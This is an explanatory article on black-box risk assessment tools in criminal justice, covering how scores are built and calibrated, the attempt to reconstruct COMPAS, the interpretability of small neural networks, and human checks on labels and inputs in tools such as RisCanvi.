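# Black-box risk tools in criminal justice: human checks at intermediate stages, and explanation methods for legal review

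## How a risk score is made and used in a criminal case

In criminal justice, a risk tool is a statistical instrument that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or break the conditions of release. Judges consult these scores when deciding on bail or a sentence, parole boards when considering release, and probation officers when deciding how closely to supervise a person in the community. Most tools have a similar basic design. According to the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI laboratories and civil society groups, the tool turns facts about a person (demographic details, criminal history, questionnaire answers) into numbers and combines them into a score. Agencies then often sort the scores into risk brackets.

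*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, concludes that most instruments in use around the world rely on older statistical methods, chiefly regression formulas and tables of points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose results are combined) at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. Another exception is used in prisons. The prison service for England and Wales (HMPPS) chose a boosted-tree method, the Explainable Boosting Machine, for its *Violence in Prisons Estimator*. Even a simple formula can be opaque to the person it scores, for instance because a company keeps it secret.

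### The main tools

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial American tool sold by equivant, formerly Northpointe. Equivant publishes little about how the tool works, though outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a linear regression. The PSA (Public Safety Assessment) is an American pretrial tool with published rules. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine factors to produce separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) dates from the 1990s and is among the most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation. It came out of clinical psychology and criminology, not machine learning.

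Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used OASys (Offender Assessment System), which has statistical predictors of reoffending built in, since 2002. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) classes it as an actuarial framework, not as AI, and notes that a successor, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, is due to replace it during 2026. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi, which scores each inmate on 43 risk factors and sorts the results into red, yellow and green, according to Euronews (2024). *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the firm Dribia Data Research, discusses the algorithm used at that time under two headings, weighted sum and logistic regression.

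### From record to decision

A hypothetical 23-year-old defendant has two prior convictions and once missed a court date, and the police have just arrested him again. His file goes through a chain of stages, called a pipeline, before the judge makes a decision. The raw records are coded as inputs, a model uses those inputs to calculate a score, and the score is converted into a risk band for the judge to consider. An intermediate stage is any point between the raw records and the final decision.

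Developers built the tool before his arrest. To build a tool, they need past cases with known outcomes, and they have to choose which recorded outcome to predict, called the label. For the predictors in the OASys family, the label is proven reoffending. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Ministry of Justice test of those predictors, counted an offence if the person committed it within two years and it led to a conviction or a formal caution. The PSA uses arrest as the label for two of its scores, which Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* mistakenly describes as risks of conviction.

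The difference matters in practice because neither arrest nor conviction is the same as crime. In an example from Brookings, estimates put marijuana use at roughly equal rates across racial groups in the United States, yet courts have convicted Black Americans of possession at higher rates. A model trained on those convictions would rate Black defendants as riskier even if their conduct were identical to that of other defendants. Labels can also be missing, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have returned to court if released. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that only about half of the cases collected for the PSA, some 750,000, were usable. In the rest, the person had been detained or the data were incomplete.

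The next step is coding, which turns each input into a feature. The invented defendant has three features, all yes-or-no questions: is he under 25 (*x*₁), does he have two or more prior convictions (*x*₂), and does his record show a missed court date (*x*₃)? He scores 1, for yes, on each. Coding loses information, since a man with nine convictions also gets a 1 on the second feature. It also requires judgement, even about categories that look obvious. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) has a section for each PSA factor, including about three pages on what counts as a pending charge.

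The model is the rule that combines the features. Logistic regression, the method behind many of these tools, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With weights invented for this case:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −2.0 + 0.8*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃

For the defendant, *z* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.60. In a real tool, the weights come from training. A computer tries many versions of the formula on the past cases, compares each version's predictions with the labels, and keeps the version with the smallest error. Developers usually hold back some of the cases to test the finished formula on cases that were not used to fit it.

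A score of 60 per cent means that, if the model is right, about 60 in every 100 people with the defendant's three features would meet the chosen label. The formula can't identify which 60. The Partnership on AI considers this a basic legal problem, because the weights reflect what other people did and a defendant is entitled to a sentence based on his own conduct. Brookings replies that a judge's forecast also draws on experience of similar people. This is a fair point about prediction, but it leaves open whether a court should predict at all when setting a punishment.

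Few courts use the percentage itself. Cut-offs called thresholds convert it into a risk band. Suppose the invented tool rates anything under 30 per cent as low risk, anything from 30 up to 50 as medium, and the rest as high. The defendant would be rated high risk. The PSA adds another step. Each locality must first write a table that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge sees a recommendation based on that local policy.

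The judge then makes the decision. The score is only advice, and judges often depart from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the judge as having the same recorded facts as the tool, along with information the tool cannot register, such as remorse, and a good deal of noise, such as demeanour, fatigue and whatever is vivid that morning. A sentencing judge also has aims other than prevention, such as retribution. Sometimes there is no current score. RisCanvi assessments lapse after six months, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

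### Errors, ranking and calibration

A tool can go wrong about a person in two ways. A false positive is someone whom the tool places above the threshold and who does not go on to reoffend; a false negative is someone below the threshold who does. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Take 1,000 released defendants, of whom the police later rearrest 300, and apply the two cut-offs of the invented tool:

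| Threshold | People above it | Of these, rearrested | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 250 | 130 | 120 | 170 |
| 30 per cent | 500 | 210 | 290 | 90 |

The lower threshold flags 80 more people who reoffend and 170 more who do not. Which row is better depends on how a society weighs a needless detention against a preventable crime, which statistics cannot determine. Someone chose the threshold before the defendant came to court. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to this choice because when fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that labels everyone safe is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

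Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of reoffenders the tool correctly flags against the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the points from the table's two rows gives an AUC of about 0.67.

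Real tools perform at a similar level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. For nine sentencing tools, the values ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, or from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An older meta-analysis in the same review gives average AUCs of 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. At an AUC of 0.70, a tool ranks the wrong person higher in about three out of ten pairs.

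Whether these figures are good depends on the rating scale, so a court that hears only a label such as "excellent" learns very little. The pretrial figures come from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, in which Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies and called the results typically "good to excellent". Under the convention set out in R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, anything from 0.71 upwards is excellent. On the British ministry's stricter scale, used by Craik and colleagues, 0.71 is only acceptable and excellent starts at about 0.785.

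AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, but not its calibration, which is how closely predicted rates match actual ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 60 per cent of the people it scores at 60 per cent will reoffend. Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in England and Wales in the second half of 2018. Within two years, 45.07 per cent had a proven reoffence. The main tool for predicting general reoffending, the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, had predicted a rate 3.82 percentage points higher. The ministry considered this gap small enough to call the tool well calibrated. The tool also ranked people well, scoring 0.736 on an equivalent of AUC that allows for people who leave the study early.

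The same predictor did much worse on people already partway through their time in the community. In the high band it overstated reoffending by 17.11 points, because the formula does not lower the score for months without an offence. A tool can also rank people well but be poorly calibrated. The ministry's predictor for offences involving indecent images of children ranked people excellently but forecast far too little reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. A judge who reads a percentage will therefore often have no evidence that people given that percentage reoffend at that rate.

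### Two meanings of supervision

"Supervising" the intermediate stages of a risk tool can mean two things, neither related to probation. One is the machine-learning sense, supplying labels during training. Developers normally label only the final outcome, but they can also label an intermediate stage. For example, staff might mark thousands of old case files for unstable housing, and developers might then train a network to predict unstable housing first and rearrest second. This all happens before the tool is used in a defendant's case, and it isn't a check on any particular defendant's score.

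In law and in ordinary speech, supervision means that a person checks the work. For example, a clerk sees "missed court date: 1" on a defendant's report, finds in the docket that he was in hospital that day and the court excused him, and changes the entry to 0. A checkpoint is an intermediate stage where someone can inspect a value and change it before it affects the decision.

Either kind of supervision can exist without the other. A network may have labels for its middle stage while the court sees only the final score, and a clerk can correct a feature that no model had to learn. Brookings recommends that judges keep the power to overrule a tool and give a detailed explanation when they do. This check comes at the very end of the pipeline, and a judge can use it without knowing what produced the score. The clerk's correction is narrower, changing one feature and leaving the rest of the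 formula as it was. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) allows for such corrections by requiring every report to show the person's result on all nine factors beside the three scores. It also forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid human error, so a corrected value has to go back through the software.

### What a legal reviewer can ask

Legal review is the examination of a tool or a score by a court, a defendant, a regulator or an appointed auditor. Four questions cover most of what such a reviewer needs to know:

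1. Is the tool valid for this use?
2. Were this person's data right?
3. Did a forbidden ground, such as race, matter to the score?
4. What would have changed the result?

Validity is broader than accuracy on test data, and the Partnership on AI distinguishes the two. A tool may predict outcomes well in the cases held back for testing and still mislead, because the label it predicts is a poor proxy for crime or because the tool has been moved to another county or another kind of decision. Assessing validity takes evidence about thousands of people, which a defendant's own file does not contain.

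A Wisconsin court had a COMPAS report before it when it sentenced Eric Loomis. He argued that he could not test the accuracy of the information used against him without knowing how the score was calculated. In 2016, the state's supreme court held that it was enough for him to see the inputs and outputs. Seeing the inputs lets a defendant catch a wrong entry, but not determine how much that entry affected the score.

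The influence of forbidden grounds is harder to trace. Risk tools do not use race as an input, but age and postcode can carry some of the same information, and Black defendants in American data are younger on average than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can also do harm. A tool that ignores gender tends to overstate women's risk. Loomis objected that COMPAS used gender, but the court accepted its use because it improved accuracy. Comparing error rates between groups does not resolve the matter either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that where groups reoffend at different recorded rates, a tool cannot in general make its positive predictions equally reliable for every group and also equalise false positive and false negative rates.

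The last question has a definite answer once the formula is known. If the clerk removes the hypothetical defendant's missed court date, his score falls from 60 to 43 per cent and his band from high to medium. If he had been 25, his score would have been 40 per cent, and if he had had fewer than two convictions, it would have been 38 per cent. Any one of these changes would have moved him out of the high band, but he can contest only an entry that is wrong. A cut-off of 65 per cent would also have put him in the medium band, even if nothing about him had changed.

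## Why the path from record to score can be opaque

The invented tool in the previous section was easy to check because its formula was public, short and simple enough for a calculator. Real tools often lack at least one of these qualities. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep the method secret. The method may be public, but the people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the model may be so large and complex that even experts cannot follow how it reaches a result.

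Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or an independent expert can make up for missing skill. Neither helps much when even experts cannot follow the model. In that case, an agency has to choose a simpler model or study the complex one with special methods. A court that orders the wrong remedy may learn nothing. For example, if a vendor hands over a complete file of millions of decision rules, the defendant still can't tell why the tool rated him high risk.

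### Secrecy and the attempt to reconstruct COMPAS

Secrecy often has several sources. In *Layered Opacity*, Winters describes vendors that claim trade secrets and American agencies that accept restrictive contracts and withhold as many records as state law allows. The details most often kept secret are the factors in a tool, the weight of each factor and the research behind the tool. Often the agency that uses the tool does not know these details either.

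COMPAS is the most famous case. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of its formula from public data. They started with the vendor's guide for practitioners, which gives an equation for the violent reoffending score. In simplified notation, with *w* for weights that the vendor does not publish and that may differ from term to term, it is:

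violent score = −*w* × age − *w* × age at first arrest + *w* × history of violence + *w* × vocation and education + *w* × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The software converts the raw total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

Rudin and colleagues used data from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had published most of it, and the researchers added probation records from the county clerk. They had eight of the nine items on violent history but none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use. They therefore could not use the obvious method of fitting a formula to the scores, because the missing answers might vary with age and distort age's apparent effect.

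They looked at the lowest scores instead. In the published equation, only the two age terms can reduce a score. At any given age, the lowest raw score should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age who has the lowest possible value on every subscale. If the data contain such a person for most ages, the lowest scores show the effect of age alone, even without the missing answers.

These lowest scores lay on a curve, not on the straight line that the published equation implies. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year lowers the violent score by 0.205 until about age 22, by 0.070 until about 34, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.026 after that. By these estimates, a year counts nearly eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 60-year-old. A defence lawyer who relied on the vendor's equation would have assumed that a year counted the same for both.

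The curve also affects an argument about race. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants with similar criminal histories, but its analysis sorted ages into three broad groups. Since Black defendants in the data were younger on average, groups this broad could make an effect of age look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and got the same result. They then subtracted their own estimate of the age effect from the violent score and tried to predict the remainder. In their most accurate model, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.452 to 0.443.

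Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account, but they could offer this only as a hypothesis because the real formula was unavailable. This conclusion concerns only how the score is calculated. A score that ignores race can still produce more false positives in one group. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS on ProPublica's measure.

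The effect of criminal history was harder to reconstruct. After the researchers subtracted the effect of age, a person's record explained surprisingly little of the remaining score. Some people with long records had very low scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Without the formula, the researchers could not tell whether this was a typing error, a fault in the calculation or the formula working as designed.

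Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the vendor, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer parts of that reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the equation an informal description, in a guide that was never meant to cover technical details such as transformations of the variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the software transforms age before weighting it, as they had suspected. That seems a fair reading, though the vendor did not confirm the particular curve.

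Another of the vendor's objections was more serious. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer pattern appeared, and they accepted that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their earlier finding of a weak dependence may therefore partly reflect a wrong guess about the inputs. Their finding on age depends less on that guess. The episode shows how secrecy can hinder outside analysis, since a published coding manual would have quickly settled whether to count arrests or charges.

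Jackson and Mendoza also argued that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. This is hard to reconcile with Winters' account of agencies that do not know what is inside the tools they use. It may be true of COMPAS, but Rudin and colleagues point out that the agency is not the person being scored. They add that a judge needs the weights too. A judge who wants to give credit for a new drug treatment programme can't weigh it against the score without knowing how much age and prior record contributed.

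The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. The questionnaire has 137 items, and Rudin and colleagues had warned that a form this long invites data-entry errors. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written about an earlier article, maintains that most of the items measure a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agree that the violent score uses at most 26. The number matters to anyone checking a report for errors. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, and the errors are independent, about 75 per cent of people will have at least one error in 137 items, but only about 23 per cent will have one in 26. The vendor's documents list the items in each subscale, so a defendant can find out which items enter the score, but not their weights.

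Even when a tool's formula is secret, anyone with its scores and the later outcomes can test how well it predicts. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) is one such test, covering four years at a jail in New Mexico. It cites Jackson and Mendoza for the previous validation there in 2020. A court can use such a study to judge whether the tool works for the jail's population, but not to learn why a particular prisoner received a given score.

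### Published rules that few people can read

Even with full disclosure, understanding a formula takes technical skill. In the logistic formula from the previous section, a missed court date has a weight of 0.7, which raised the hypothetical defendant's score from 43 to 60 per cent. For an older person with fewer than two prior convictions, the same entry raises the score from 12 to 21 per cent. A lawyer who read 0.7 as a fixed number of percentage points would be wrong in both cases, because the formula adds the weight before converting the total into a probability. Anyone with some training in statistics will see this, but many defendants and lawyers will not.

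The staff who operate a tool may have the same difficulty. Chicago's police department spent ten years and more than $3.8 million on models that estimated people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Winters reports that in 2020 the city's inspector general raised concerns about poorly trained staff gathering the information for the models. Neither the department nor RAND, the research organisation appointed to evaluate the work, had assessed versions 2 to 5. By then, the police had begun to phase out the models. Better training and regular evaluation would have met both criticisms without a new way of explaining the models.

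### Random forests in Durham and Pennsylvania

A system can be too complex for experts to understand even when nobody is hiding anything and no machine learning is involved. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a government system may contain thousands of hand-written rules, each clear by itself, whose combined effect no person can grasp. Clear rules can also have hidden effects. They give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. This effect isn't apparent from the rule's wording, so a reviewer has to compare the rule with data about real applicants.

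Random forests are complex in another way, because they combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees by vote. A single tree is easy to read. It is a flow chart of questions, such as whether the person is under 25 and, if so, whether he has two or more prior convictions, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A computer builds each tree from a different random sample of past cases and, at every question, considers only a random selection of features.

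Durham Constabulary in England used a random forest model called HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool) to help custody officers decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Marion Oswald, Jamie Grace and colleagues described it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2018). HART used 34 features and had 509 trees, which together contained more than four million decision points. The force has since stopped using it.

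In a forest of this size, 290 of the 509 trees might vote "high" for the hypothetical defendant. If the clerk corrects the record of his missed court date and runs the forest again, that number might fall to 240. A person can check the inputs and see for certain what a correction does in this way, without understanding the forest. Explaining the change is harder, because at least 50 trees would have changed their result, each after its own series of questions, and no short statement covers all of them. Even reading all the trees would not give a person a reason he could argue with in court.

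Pennsylvania's parole tool, mentioned in the previous section, is the same kind of model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that opacity may be one reason why so few agencies have adopted such models. Another may be that the models improve little on older methods, since simulations give mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better. Machine learning has the greatest advantage with images, sound and text, which contain complicated patterns, while a risk tool usually works from a short list of facts such as age, criminal record and employment.

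### A neural network small enough to work by hand

Neural networks are the usual choice for images, sound and text. A network passes its inputs through layers of small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total. The results are intermediate values that no clerk entered and that do not appear on any report.

A network with two units is enough to show how this works. Let *Y*, *P* and *M* stand for the three features from the previous section (under 25, two or more prior convictions, a missed court date), again coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. With weights invented for this example, the units and the score are:

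*h*₁ = max(0, *Y* + *P* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *P* + *M* − 1)

score = 0.2 + 0.3*h*₁ + 0.2*h*₂

The "max" turns any negative total into 0, so *h*₁ is 1 only for someone who is young and has the prior convictions, and *h*₂ is 1 only for someone who has the prior convictions and a missed court date. The hypothetical defendant has all three features, so both units equal 1 and his score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

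| Features of the defendant | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, prior convictions, missed court date | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Under 25, prior convictions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prior convictions, missed court date | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Under 25, missed court date | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

A reviewer can read this network completely. Everyone starts at 0.2. Youth combined with prior convictions adds 0.3, and prior convictions combined with a missed court date add 0.2. The reviewer can also see that, unlike in the logistic formula, a missed court date makes no difference for someone without prior convictions. A court could then debate whether that policy is acceptable.

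### Why larger networks resist this reading

The two units were easy to name because each responded to one combination of facts. But training adjusts the weights only to reduce prediction errors, and a unit that responds to several combinations may reduce them just as well. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *Y* + *P* + *M* − 1) outputs 1 for a young man with prior convictions, for a young man with a missed court date and for an older man with both. A reviewer who sees only the 1 cannot tell these people apart. In a large network, a single unit may respond to many unrelated patterns.

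A network can also spread one idea over many units. Suppose it has three copies of *h*₁, each with a weight of 0.1, instead of one unit with a weight of 0.3. The scores stay the same. A reviewer who switches off one copy sees the defendant's score fall from 0.7 to 0.6 and may conclude that youth combined with prior convictions adds 0.1 to the score, when it adds 0.3. In a trained network, the pieces are not exact copies, so finding them all is much harder.

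Nor do the sizes of the weights have a fixed meaning. If *h*₁ becomes twice as large and its weight drops from 0.3 to 0.15, every score is unchanged. The whole arrangement of units can change too. This network has only one:

*k* = max(0, 0.3*Y* + 0.5*P* + 0.2*M* − 0.5)

score = 0.2 + *k*

The second network gives the same score as the two-unit network for all eight combinations of the three facts, but it has no unit for youth combined with prior convictions. A lawyer who asked to inspect that intermediate value would find it in only one of the networks, even though both would give every defendant the same score. Internal values are therefore evidence only of how one particular network calculates, and a vendor that retrains its model may have to label and check all of them again.

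Researchers have methods for interpreting larger networks, including probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes test whether a given fact can be recovered from a network's internal values. Sparse autoencoders try to separate mixed signals into single concepts.

### Where neural networks enter justice work

Police forces use neural networks to match faces. A typical system converts a photograph into a long list of numbers and searches a database for the most similar lists. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a witness would mention, such as the shape of a nose. Winters lists Clearview AI among the systems in police use and cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which women of colour faced the greatest risk of a false match. An officer can check the result by comparing the two photographs, but cannot check how the system reached it.

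Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe other software, in use or proposed, that helps courts and lawyers sort cases, search and summarise legal documents, transcribe speech and evaluate evidence. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can perform many of these tasks. These models may influence a risk score without being part of the risk tool. For example, if a summary of the docket left out that the court had excused an absence, a clerk might record it as a missed court date, and even a simple formula would then produce a wrong score.

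Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a neural network directly on court records from 2,533 criminal cases in a mid-sized American city. The network predicts what will happen at the next hearing in a case. Its inputs include the charges, the defendant's age, race, gender and prior cases, the bond and the clerk's notes. A language model called BERT first turns each note into a list of numbers. The network then calculates probabilities for 20 events, such as a guilty plea or the setting of bond.

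Given the number of events to expect at the next hearing, the network got 57 per cent of its predictions right, compared with 18 per cent for random guesses based on how common each event was. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that this makes the network look better than it would in practice, since nobody knows the number in advance. An older type of network got 59 per cent right. The researchers kept the newer type, a transformer, for their analysis partly because its internal values are easier to compare from one hearing to the next.

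Those internal values come in lists of 896 numbers, compared with two in the network worked by hand. Rosen and Culotta therefore studied the model mainly from outside, for instance by changing one input and observing how the predictions changed. The number of prior cases had the most influence, and race had less. This result does not show how much race affects the predictions indirectly, because a person's prior cases may reflect where police make arrests. The model is meant to help outside observers study a court and find unusual cases, not to score defendants for a judge.

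According to R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, Curt Levey and Ryan Hagemann argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that disclosure rules cannot work for machine learning because its models are black boxes, and that such rules would also undermine trade secrets. Levey and Hagemann wanted to hold companies accountable in other ways.

The institute, an American think tank, replied that most risk tools in use were simple enough to work out with pen and paper, so the argument did not apply to them. As a customer, the government can also refuse to buy a tool unless the contract makes the code, the weights and anonymised training data public. For complex models, the institute argued, an expert with the training data and method could rebuild the model repeatedly to look for anomalies, or build simpler models that approximate it to test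 for bias.

The reply refutes the claim that disclosure is useless. Training data, labels, thresholds and error rates are informative for any kind of model, and a poor choice of label is as visible in the documents for a neural network as in those for a points table. But a rebuilt network may match the original's accuracy and still differ from it internally, as the one-unit and two-unit networks did. With real data, it may also score some individuals differently. Rebuilding a model can help show whether that type of model tends to treat a group unfairly, but a defendant who wants to know why he received his score needs access to the model that produced it.

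## Checking the stages before and after the model

A court with no access to a model can still check much of the pipeline around it. People choose the label, fill in the inputs, set the thresholds and act on the risk band, and a second person can inspect each of these steps. Whether the inspection helps depends on what that person knows and can change.

### What makes a check effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, started from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argued that a person can do this only under four conditions:

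- Causal power: the person can make a relevant change to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what a given intervention would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by routine may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires.

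The clerk who corrected the hypothetical defendant's missed court date had epistemic access, because he could read the docket. He had causal power only if the software recalculated the score. If it had stored his correction but left the old score in the file, he would have had what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an action that only seems to make a difference, like pressing a broken stop button.

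The definition deliberately doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is sufficient, since that varies with the setting, so a court can't get a minimum standard from it. It is also conceptual, and isn't backed by an experiment showing that people who meet the conditions catch more errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight jobs, relates its advice to the same conditions. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

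RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, provides evidence on most of the visible stages. According to Dribia Data Research, staff often begin with a short screening of ten factors, which rates a person as high or low risk. A high rating for any of the behaviours it predicts leads to the full assessment, which uses 43 factors and three risk bands. Some people, such as those convicted of violent offences, go straight to the full assessment. The tool makes separate predictions for self-harm, violence in prison, breach of a sentence (for example, while on leave), general reoffending and violent reoffending.

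### Labels

Suppose a man leaves prison in January 2015. In 2016, the police arrest him for theft and a court acquits him. In 2017, after a trial that took years, he returns to prison for a robbery he committed in 2012. He would count as a reoffender under a tool that predicts rearrest or any return to prison, but not under one that predicts conviction for a crime committed after release.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, argue against using rearrest as a label because of bias in the records and because an arrest has not been tested in court. They give COMPAS and OASys as examples of tools that use it. The OASys example is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Justice's own test of the predictors, which counted convictions and formal cautions.

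The label they describe for RisCanvi is stricter. It counts people as reoffenders if, within five years of release, they commit a new crime for which they enter prison to serve a sentence. Applying this definition by hand is slow and prone to error, and the authorities do not do it regularly, so the tool often lacks recent training data. Singh and Castillo translated the legal rules into an algorithm that labels each release automatically. In outline, it does the following:

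1. Ignore any case that belongs to the sentence the person has just finished.
2. If another case ended in conviction, find the earliest crime in it that the person committed after release.
3. If another case led to preventive custody, take the date of detention.
4. Label the person a reoffender if any of these dates falls within five years of release.

After each run, researchers from the Catalan Department of Justice checked a random sample of the algorithm's labels and noted why particular ones were wrong. Singh and Castillo revised the rules and ran the algorithm again, until its labels fully matched the researchers'. They then compared its output with existing official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The finished dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as the current tool was trained on. Singh and Castillo used it to train new scoring models.

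This check was effective because the researchers could see the labels and the cases behind them, and their reasons led to changes in the rules. One correction could then fix every label with the same fault. A clerk who corrects a defendant's file helps only that defendant, but does so in time for the hearing.

However, the match shows only that the algorithm follows the department's definition, which is still a proxy for crime. The checkers also worked for the department that runs RisCanvi, although they took no part in designing the new models. A defence lawyer might object to step 3 because a person in preventive custody may not have been convicted.

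Dribia Data Research audited the same tool with a broader label. For general reoffending, it counted new community sentences as well as returns to prison, because it judged this closer to the definition in the RisCanvi manual. It had no usable data on crimes that people committed during leave or conditional release. Error rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, and anyone can see this from the written definitions without access to the model's code.

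### Inputs

Many inputs come from people's answers and judgements, which can be wrong. According to The Conversation, OASys uses information from probation officers' interviews and from self-assessment questionnaires. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports complaints from prisoners that they could not challenge inaccuracies and falsehoods in the system. The complaints describe a stage where the person who knows the facts best cannot correct the record, though they do not establish how common the errors are.

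Some of the 43 factors in RisCanvi are easier to check than others. Singh and Castillo divide them into 20 static factors, such as age at first offence, and 23 dynamic ones that can change, such as level of education. For a legal reviewer, this division matters less than whether a document could settle a dispute about a factor. The reviewer can use a court record to check how many victims were injured or whether a prisoner escaped, but cannot check in the same way whether he is hostile, reckless or irresponsible, which are also factors.

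Some of the coding rules need review as well. RisCanvi lets officers answer with a question mark when they don't know. Dribia Data Research found that in the self-harm formula, a question mark under drug abuse adds three points to a prisoner's score, as many as a yes. For past self-harm, only a yes adds the three points. There may be a clinical reason for the difference, but a prisoner can't ask what it is unless he knows the rule.

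The auditors also found gaps and errors in the data. In a research file of 3,562 released prisoners, 855 had no entries for any risk factor. Two records in another file had negative ages. The RisCanvi software is not fully connected to the prison service's other databases, so it cannot automatically compare an officer's answers with information the service already holds. Such a check would catch an impossible age or a missed disciplinary report without changing the model.

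A single answer can be decisive. The audit includes a worked example for violence in prison, which uses the screening version and a formula simple enough to add up by hand:

| Answer that earns the points | Points | Prisoner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 | 3 |
| Conduct problems in prison | 3 | 0 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 | 0 |
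| Lack of money | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5, so he is low risk. He would have had 5 points if the officer had also recorded conduct problems, or if he had been awaiting trial. A lawyer could question both the higher score for awaiting trial and the two points for poverty. Some formulas of this type also include sex, nationality and being under 30.

### When two assessors disagree

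Accuracy against a record is one test of an input. Another is whether two assessors would give the same answer about the same person. Suppose two officers independently rate 100 prisoners for hostility. They agree that 20 are hostile and that 60 are not, and they disagree about the other 20, with each officer calling ten of them hostile. They agree in 80 per cent of cases, but part of that is luck. Each officer says yes 30 times in 100, so by chance alone they would agree in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent of cases. A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes this share:

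kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The officers' kappa is about halfway between, so their 80 per cent agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds. For a prisoner near a cut-off, the risk band may depend on which officer interviewed him.

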